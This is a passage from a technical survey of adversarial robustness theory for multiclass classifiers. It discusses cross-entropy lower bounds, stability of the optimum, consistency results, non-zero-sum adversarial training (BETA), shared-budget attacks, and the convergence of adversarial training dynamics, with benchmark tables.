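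The quadratic loss is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the vector with a 1 at the true class. It depends on all the probabilities, so the barycentre theorem doesn't cover it, but the dual does. The optimal classifier computes each class's probability by subtracting that class's penalty from a common level, halving the result and replacing negative values with zero. In the triangle, the lowest quadratic risk is 1/2 if only pairs can meet and 2/3 if all three can meet.

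For a finite data set, the power-loss problem is α-fair packing, a problem from economics and computer science in which income is divided among several parties and certain groups have a limit on their total. Each training example is a party with income q, and each group of examples that can meet may receive at most 1 in total. The parameter α measures aversion to inequality.

In a simple case, five examples have equal mass, and a central one conflicts with the other four, which don't conflict with each other. At α = 0, the optimum has q = 0 for the central example and q = 1 for the others. Cross-entropy never sets q to 0 for any example, so it gives the central one q = 0.2 and the others q = 0.8, which raises the error of a drawn label from 0.2 to 0.32.

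### Numerical bounds

García Trillos and García Trillos computed these bounds for two small data sets. The first had three Gaussian clusters in the plane with 20 points each. As ε grew, the lowest cross-entropy rose to ln 3, the loss of a classifier that guesses uniformly. The second had 50 MNIST images of each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. For these images, they allowed groups of at most two or three classes, which still gives a valid lower bound and made little difference at small radii. When the limit applied to each pixel separately, the solver failed to converge for cross-entropy at large radii. A bound from a smaller α is still valid there, because the power losses increase with α.

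They report an improvement over the older approach, which used the lowest zero-one error as a lower bound on cross-entropy. When three classes are fully confused, the bound rises from 0.667 to 1.099. Part of this gain follows from Jensen's inequality alone. If no randomized rule has an error below e, no cross-entropy is below −ln(1 − e), which is ln 3 ≈ 1.099 for e = 2/3. The new program is more useful when the conflicts are uneven. In the example with one central conflict, e = 0.2 gives a Jensen bound of only 0.223, while the true minimum is 0.500.

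Neither experiment includes a trained network, so they don't show how far practical training is from the multiclass cross-entropy bound.

### How stable the optimum is

All these values depend on which examples the adversary can move to the same point, so a hard limit on distance makes them as unstable as in the two-class game. Kim and Kwon give an example with three equally likely classes at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), where distance is the sum of the absolute coordinate differences and ε = 1. The adversary can move all three to the origin, so the lowest error of a randomized rule is 2/3. If the third example starts even slightly farther left, it can't meet either of the others, and the lowest error drops to 1/3. The lowest cross-entropy also falls, from ln 3 ≈ 1.099 to (2/3) ln 2 ≈ 0.462.

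Kim and Kwon therefore prove their limit theorems for an adversary whose penalty grows smoothly with the distance it moves an example. Let Rₙ be the lowest zero-one risk, after subtracting this penalty, on n random examples. They show that √n times the difference between Rₙ and its expected value approaches a normal distribution whose variance is that of the optimal dual function at a random example. This function takes values between 0 and 1, so with 10,000 examples the standard deviation of Rₙ is at most about half a percentage point.

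The theorem assumes that the optimal dual function is unique, which Kim and Kwon prove only for two classes. For any number of classes, they prove that the optimal attack is unique if the classes have densities and connected supports.

The theorem also does not cover the difference between the expected value of Rₙ and the true risk, the kind of bias that Bhagoji and colleagues saw in 100 dimensions. A second theorem is centred on the true risk, but it requires adding the same random noise to the sample and to the true distribution.

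The smoother penalty also makes saddle points stable, meaning that as the sample grows, some subsequence of optimal classifiers and attacks converges to a saddle point for the true distribution. The bound on the learned classifier's excess risk falls slowly, only at order n^(−1/d) in d ≥ 3 dimensions, so halving it in ten dimensions takes about 1,000 times as much data. The rate is better if the data lie near a low-dimensional set. These results are all for the zero-one loss and do not cover the cross-entropy program.

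### Which consistency results extend beyond two classes

| Result for two classes | With more than two classes |
|---|---|
| Minimax theorem for convex surrogates | holds for softmax-type classifiers (García Trillos and García Trillos) |
| Minimax theorem for non-convex surrogates | can fail |
| Minimax theorem for deterministic rules under the zero-one loss | can fail (Dai and colleagues) |
| H-consistency bounds for worst-case ρ-margin losses | hold (Zhong) |
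| Only rescaled zero-one losses rank all classifiers by robust error | holds (Le and colleagues) |
| Exact condition for consistency on every distribution | no known version |
| Uniqueness condition for convex losses | no known version |
| Bounds on the rate of convergence over all measurable functions | no known version (Frank treats two classes) |

Le and colleagues, whose literature survey includes work from 2026, describe both consistency characterizations as binary. No multiclass counterpart seems to have appeared since.

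The binary proof doesn't extend directly to more than two classes, because it requires the lowest error on optimally attacked data to equal the lowest adversarial error. In the triangle, the lowest error on optimally attacked data is 1/2, while the lowest adversarial error of a deterministic rule is 2/3. A multiclass theorem would have to measure the error of labels drawn at random instead, or compare the error with something other than the value of the game.

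The H-consistency bounds avoid this problem because they don't rely on the game. Mao and colleagues built a worst-case loss ℓ_ρ from the ρ-margin function, which equals 1 whenever the true class doesn't outscore its rival. For any two classes that can meet, at least one therefore has a loss of Φ^τ(1) or more. At most one class in the triangle can have a smaller loss, so the risk is at least (2/3)Φ^τ(1). A rule attains this minimum if it puts class 1 first wherever the adversary can move a class-1 example, ranks classes that are out of reach below those within reach, and keeps all scores at least ρ apart. The minimizability gaps cancel, and under the bound with the corrected constant, the excess error is at most the excess of ℓ_ρ divided by Φ^τ(1).

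So in this example ℓ_ρ leads to the best deterministic rule, while cross-entropy can lead to one that is always wrong. But an adversary who moves first can force a risk of only ½Φ^τ(1) under ℓ_ρ. The game for this non-convex loss therefore has no value unless the learner randomizes, even though the minimax theorem for two classes did not require the loss to be convex.

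## 2023–2026: Training algorithms, and attacks that maximize a surrogate

The results so far assume that the adversary finds the worst perturbation of every input and that the learner gets close to the lowest surrogate risk. In practice, the adversary takes gradient steps to increase the surrogate loss, and the learner adjusts the network slightly after each attack. Even in a game that has a saddle point, the attack can raise the loss without causing an error, and the alternating updates can fail to converge.

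### Raising the loss without causing an error

Cross-entropy divided by log 2 is an upper bound on the error, so a learner who makes it small also makes few errors. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) point out that this reasoning doesn't work for the adversary, who can raise the bound without raising the error.

Suppose class 1 is correct and the adversary can reach two points, where a three-class network gives the probabilities (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) and (0.45, 0.50, 0.05). The cross-entropy is 0.916 at the first point and 0.799 at the second. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy therefore picks the first point, where the network is right, and misses the error at the second. This happens because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, and not on whether another class has a higher probability, which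 is what causes an error.

Robey and colleagues show that this can happen even with a linear classifier. In their example, the three classes have scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁, the input is (0, −1), class 1 is correct, and the adversary may move the input up to a Euclidean distance of 0.8.

| The attack maximizes | Best shift | Scores after the shift | Cross-entropy | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
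| Cross-entropy | (0, 0.8) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.970 | 1 (correct) |
| A rival's lead over class 1 | (0.57, 0.57) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.920 | 3 (wrong) |

The objection doesn't apply with two classes and a fixed ε-ball. A positive example has its highest loss at the point in the ball with the lowest score, and if any point in the ball is misclassified, that one is. This holds for every strictly decreasing margin loss, and also for the hinge and ρ-margin losses, which are lower at every positive margin than at zero. Wherever φ isn't flat, a gradient step that increases the loss has the same direction as one that decreases the score, because the gradient of φ(f) is the gradient of f times the negative number φ′(f).

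Le and colleagues calculate that a correct prediction among K classes can have a cross-entropy of up to log K, while a wrong one can have a cross-entropy as low as log 2. So if the highest cross-entropy in the ball is below log 2, the ball contains no errors, and if it is at least log K, a perfect cross-entropy attack finds one. Such an attack can miss an error only when the maximum is between these two values. That range is empty for two classes, but it runs from 0.69 to 2.30 for ten classes and from 0.69 to 6.91 for a thousand.

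Le and colleagues' benchmarks give some idea of how much this matters. They ran Auto-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent that sets its own step sizes, with cross-entropy and with a loss based on the lead of the best rival. AutoAttack includes both of these attacks and adds others. The table gives the accuracy of one ResNet-18 per dataset, with pixel changes of up to 8/255 (4/255 for ImageNet):

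| Data | Classes | Cross-entropy attack | Lead-based attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 58.4% | 57.6% | 55.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 33.6% | 28.9% | 27.7% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 29.4% | 27.3% | 25.3% |

The cross-entropy attack overstates accuracy by 0.8 to 4.7 percentage points compared with the same search using the other loss. The gap is wider with 100 classes than with ten, as the calculation suggests, but it narrows again with a thousand. On one other CIFAR-10 network, the cross-entropy attack gives the lower accuracy (67.1% against 68.9%), so the choice of loss must also affect how well the search works.

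### Giving the two players different objectives

As a remedy, Robey and colleagues have the adversary maximize f_j − f_y, the lead of a wrong class j over the true class y. The adversary searches once for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest lead. If that lead is positive, the perturbation causes an error. If the searches are exact and the largest lead is negative, no perturbation in the ball causes one. The learner still minimizes cross-entropy on the perturbed input, so the two players' objectives are no longer opposite and the game is not zero-sum.

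The method, called BETA, works well as an attack. On nine of the strongest CIFAR-10 networks then available, 30 steps of BETA gave accuracies only 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points above AutoAttack's, in about a fifth of the time. But good attacks already avoided the problem, since one component of AutoAttack targets wrong classes one at a time. Run alone for 30 steps, that component matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine networks.

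For training, Robey and colleagues compared ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 under five attacks. The table gives each network's lowest accuracy under any of the five, both at the best checkpoint and at the end of training. (MART is a variant of adversarial training that pays more attention to misclassified examples.)

| Training method | Accuracy without attack, best checkpoint | Under attack, best checkpoint | Under attack, last checkpoint |
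|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, 10 steps | 83.7% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.6% | 43.3% | 41.0% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.8% | 44.8% | 41.1% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

At the best checkpoint, the methods are within about two points of each other. They differ more clearly at the end of training, when the first three have lost two to four points to robust overfitting, in which test accuracy under attack falls as training continues, and BETA has lost almost nothing.

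Robey and colleagues take this as evidence that the misaligned attack causes robust overfitting. It may, but the extra computation BETA uses could also explain the result, since with ten classes it runs nine searches per image and no other method was given as much computation. Overfitting is also a gap between performance on training and test images, and a misaligned attack should weaken the defence on the training images too.

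They also argue that training against a surrogate voids all guarantees of robustness, and Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), repeats that the approach is fundamentally flawed. I think this is overstated. The earlier bound on adversarial error, the worst-case surrogate risk divided by φ(0), also holds for cross-entropy with log 2 in place of φ(0), even when the loss is largest at a point the network classifies correctly. BETA's objective gives a tighter bound of the same kind, because cross-entropy at the point it selects is at least log 2 whenever an error exists.

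As before, such bounds help only when the risk is small. With two classes, the two attacks coincide, so the non-zero-sum objective is the adversarial logistic risk, which isn't adversarially consistent for every distribution. The inconsistency comes from the learner's loss, so a better attack doesn't remove it.

### One budget for all the examples

The adversary's objective matters even with two classes if ε limits how far inputs move on average, not how far each one moves. In the setting of Le and colleagues, the average of the pth power of the distance moved may not exceed ε^p. For finite p, the adversary can leave some inputs alone and move others farther than ε. The case p = ∞ is the usual W∞ ball.

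With two equally common positive examples, at 1 and −1, the score f(x) = x gets the first right and the second wrong. If p = 2 and ε² = 0.5, the adversary can use its whole budget to move the first example to 0, where it becomes an error, so the classifier is wrong on both. But the attack that maximizes the logistic loss moves the first example only to 0.63 and pushes the second from −1 to −1.93. This causes no new error but raises the average loss to 1.25, compared with 1.00 under the first attack.

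Le and colleagues' earlier ranking theorem holds for every p, as does a stronger result. At every positive ε, cross-entropy and the logistic, exponential and hinge losses can each be lower for a classifier with robust error close to 1 than for one with robust error 0. These theorems compare classifiers, whereas in the example above the surrogate misdirects the attack on a single classifier.

To maximize errors under a shared budget, the adversary mainly needs to know how far each example is from the nearest misclassified point, so that it can perturb the examples with the shortest distances first. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, had already related the robust problem to these distances. They showed that, for linear classifiers, the robust problem amounts to minimizing a regularized ramp loss. That problem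 isn't convex, but in their experiments ordinary descent methods seemed to reach the global minimum.

For a neural network these distances are hard to compute, so Le and colleagues estimate them. Their search raises a rival's lead step by step until the label changes, then bisects back towards the boundary to shorten the move. A linear program then divides the budget among the points found so as to maximize the error. The result is a lower bound on the true robust error, because the search may miss closer points. With p = 2, the average accuracies were:

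| Data | Networks tested | Points from the new search | Best of four other attacks | Points from cross-entropy attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 29.5% | 33.6% | 40.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 9.1% | 13.5% | 20.6% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 17.7% | 24.5% | 28.3% |

All the columns use the linear program, so they differ only in where the candidate points come from. Points from the lead-based version of Auto-PGD did even worse than those in the last column (43.4% on CIFAR-10), so a misaligned loss does not seem to explain the last column's weaker results. The new search seems to do better because it looks for short moves, while the Auto-PGD attacks look for the highest loss within a given radius. That advantage disappears when each input has its own limit. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, accuracy is then 58.5% under the new search and 55.5% under AutoAttack.

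### Best responses that never settle

Alternating between the adversary and the learner may not reach a saddle point, even if every attack is optimal. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studies linear classifiers w·x with the hinge loss and a penalty on the squared length of w. Given the label y, the features are independent and feature i has mean yμᵢ. The adversary may shift each feature by up to ε. In every round, the adversary chooses the best attack on the current classifier, and the learner then fully trains a new classifier on the perturbed data.

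The problem occurs even with one feature, for example when the positive examples are at 0.5, the negative ones are at −0.5, ε = 1, and the penalty is 0.05w². If w is positive, the adversary moves the positive examples to −0.5 and the negative ones to 0.5, and the best fit is w = −2. The adversary then moves the positive examples to 1.5 and the negative ones to −1.5, the best fit is w = 2/3, and the cycle repeats. Under attack, both classifiers misclassify every example. At the saddle point, w is 0 and the adversary moves both classes to 0.

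Balcan and colleagues prove that the weight on any feature with |μᵢ| ≤ ε can't keep the same nonzero sign from one round to the next. For a family of distributions with many such features, the weights never converge if the penalty is strong enough. The game still has a saddle point, whose classifier is unique and gives zero weight to all of these features.

This equilibrium is hard to reach because the adversary can have several equally good responses to the optimal classifier, and not all of them are optimal attacks. If the learner ignores a feature, every shift of that feature gives the learner the same loss. But only some shifts, such as the one that brings the feature's mean exactly to zero, ensure that the learner can't lower its loss by using the feature.

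In a simulation with 2,000 weak features and one robust feature that agrees with the label 70% of the time, alternating updates to the attack and the classifier produced a classifier with 100% accuracy on unaltered data and 0% under attack. Minimizing the worst-case loss directly, which is possible here because the worst shift has a formula, gave 70% accuracy both on unaltered data and under attack. On MNIST zeros and ones with ε = 64/255, accuracy under attack after ten rounds was about 20% with alternating updates and 80% with direct minimization.

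I doubt that this cycle explains much about ordinary adversarial training, which takes one gradient step per attack, because the cycle requires a learner that keeps training on an outdated attack. The learner in the MNIST experiment took five steps per attack. With one step, the two methods had similar accuracy under attack. The alternating method's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points with two steps, and by almost 20 in total with three. For these linear models, one gradient step on freshly attacked data is a descent step on the worst-case loss, because a small enough change to nonzero weights doesn't change the worst shift.

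### Updating the classifier and the attack together

Simultaneous small steps have a similar problem. Suppose one player picks a to minimize the product ab, the other picks b to maximize it, and both take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time. Their distance from the saddle point (0, 0) grows by about 0.5% per step. If both players instead take implicit steps, which use the gradient at the point where the step ends, the distance shrinks by about 0.5% per step. Another common remedy is to average each player's positions over time.

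In *On adversarial robustness and the use of Wasserstein ascent-descent dynamics*, by García Trillos and García Trillos (2023), the learner picks a distribution over the neurons of a very wide two-layer network, and the adversary picks a distribution over perturbed inputs, with a penalty proportional to the squared distance moved. The network's output is an average over its neurons, so a convex loss such as the squared or logistic loss makes the risk convex in the learner's distribution. A network with a fixed number of neurons lacks this convexity.

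The algorithm represents both distributions by weighted particles. Gradients move the particles, and those with better payoffs for their player gain weight. García Trillos and García Trillos prove that, in the limit of infinitely many particles, the time-averaged strategies become an approximate saddle point, to any accuracy chosen in advance.

The assumptions are strong. The payoff must be smooth, which allows sigmoid or squared ReLU neurons but not ordinary ReLUs, and the initial particles must cover the whole space of neurons and the whole space of inputs. The step sizes must shrink so quickly that each particle travels only a short total distance, and this distance must be shorter for a more accurate equilibrium. So nearly all of the guaranteed progress comes from changing the particles' weights rather than moving them, and in high dimensions the initial cover would need an enormous number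 of particles. A second theorem drops the covering condition for the inputs, but not for the neurons, if the penalty on the adversary is high enough.

Wang and Chizat (2022), in *An Exponentially Converging Particle Method for the Mixed Nash Equilibrium*, use implicit steps instead and don't need averaging. They prove that the particles converge to the exact equilibrium at an exponential rate if they start close enough to it. The equilibrium must be unique, mix only finitely many pure strategies, and satisfy a non-degeneracy condition that one can usually check only after finding the equilibrium. The payoff must also be linear in each player's distribution. The expected loss of a randomized classifier and the margin of a two-layer network are linear in this way, but the logistic loss of that network's output isn't.

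In Wang and Chizat's experiments, ordinary simultaneous steps sometimes failed to converge, while an approximation to the implicit step behaved like the exact version and needed only two gradient evaluations, compared with one for the ordinary step. For mixtures of classifiers, *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) also moves and reweights particles, but its attacker responds to the classifier's average over time.

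### When adversarial training reaches the optimal error

At an approximate saddle point, the learner's surrogate risk is nearly minimal. With a convex loss, showing that the learner's error is also nearly minimal requires a further argument. Li and Telgarsky's *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* proves both results for binary classification with the logistic loss, and its algorithm is much closer to ordinary adversarial training.

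Their network has one hidden layer of m ReLUs with random initial weights, and gradient descent trains only that layer. Before each step, the adversary finds the exact worst perturbation of each of the n training inputs. Training stops early if the weights move too far from their starting values, and the learner keeps the weights with the lowest adversarial training risk. The data may have noisy labels, and the classes may overlap within the adversary's reach.

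The proof compares the trained network with any fixed reference network whose weights are near the starting point. Three quantities bound how much worse the trained network can be on new data:

- an optimization error, which falls as the number of steps grows;
- a sampling error, which falls with n but contains the term √(τm/n), where τ is the largest Euclidean length of a perturbation;
- an approximation error from treating the network as linear in its weights, which falls only as m^(−1/6).

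The second and third trade off against each other, because a wider network needs more data under attack. With m = √n and suitable step sizes, all three go to zero as n grows, and the adversarial logistic risk converges to the lowest value that any measurable function can achieve.

The rates are very slow. Getting within a small amount γ of the minimum requires n to grow roughly as γ^(−10) when τ is fixed. Halving γ therefore takes about a thousand times as much data, even if the complexity of the reference network stays the same. The theorem shows that adversarial training can succeed in principle, but can't explain the performance of networks trained on 50,000 images.

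The learner adjusts the threshold, as described earlier, to turn a low logistic risk into a low adversarial error. At the best threshold, Li and Telgarsky bound the excess adversarial error by 1.22 times the square root of the excess logistic risk, so an excess risk of 0.0001 gives a bound of about 1.2 percentage points. If the data have a density and meet Frank's uniqueness condition, a threshold of zero also works in the limit.

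Early stopping keeps the weights in the region where the approximation holds. Li and Telgarsky note that it probably ends training well before robust overfitting begins, so their theorem doesn't explain why overfitting happens or whether early stopping is the only way to prevent it. The theorem also assumes an exact attack, which nobody knows how to compute efficiently for such networks. They leave open whether training against a weaker attack, such as projected gradient descent, would at least guarantee robustness to that attack.
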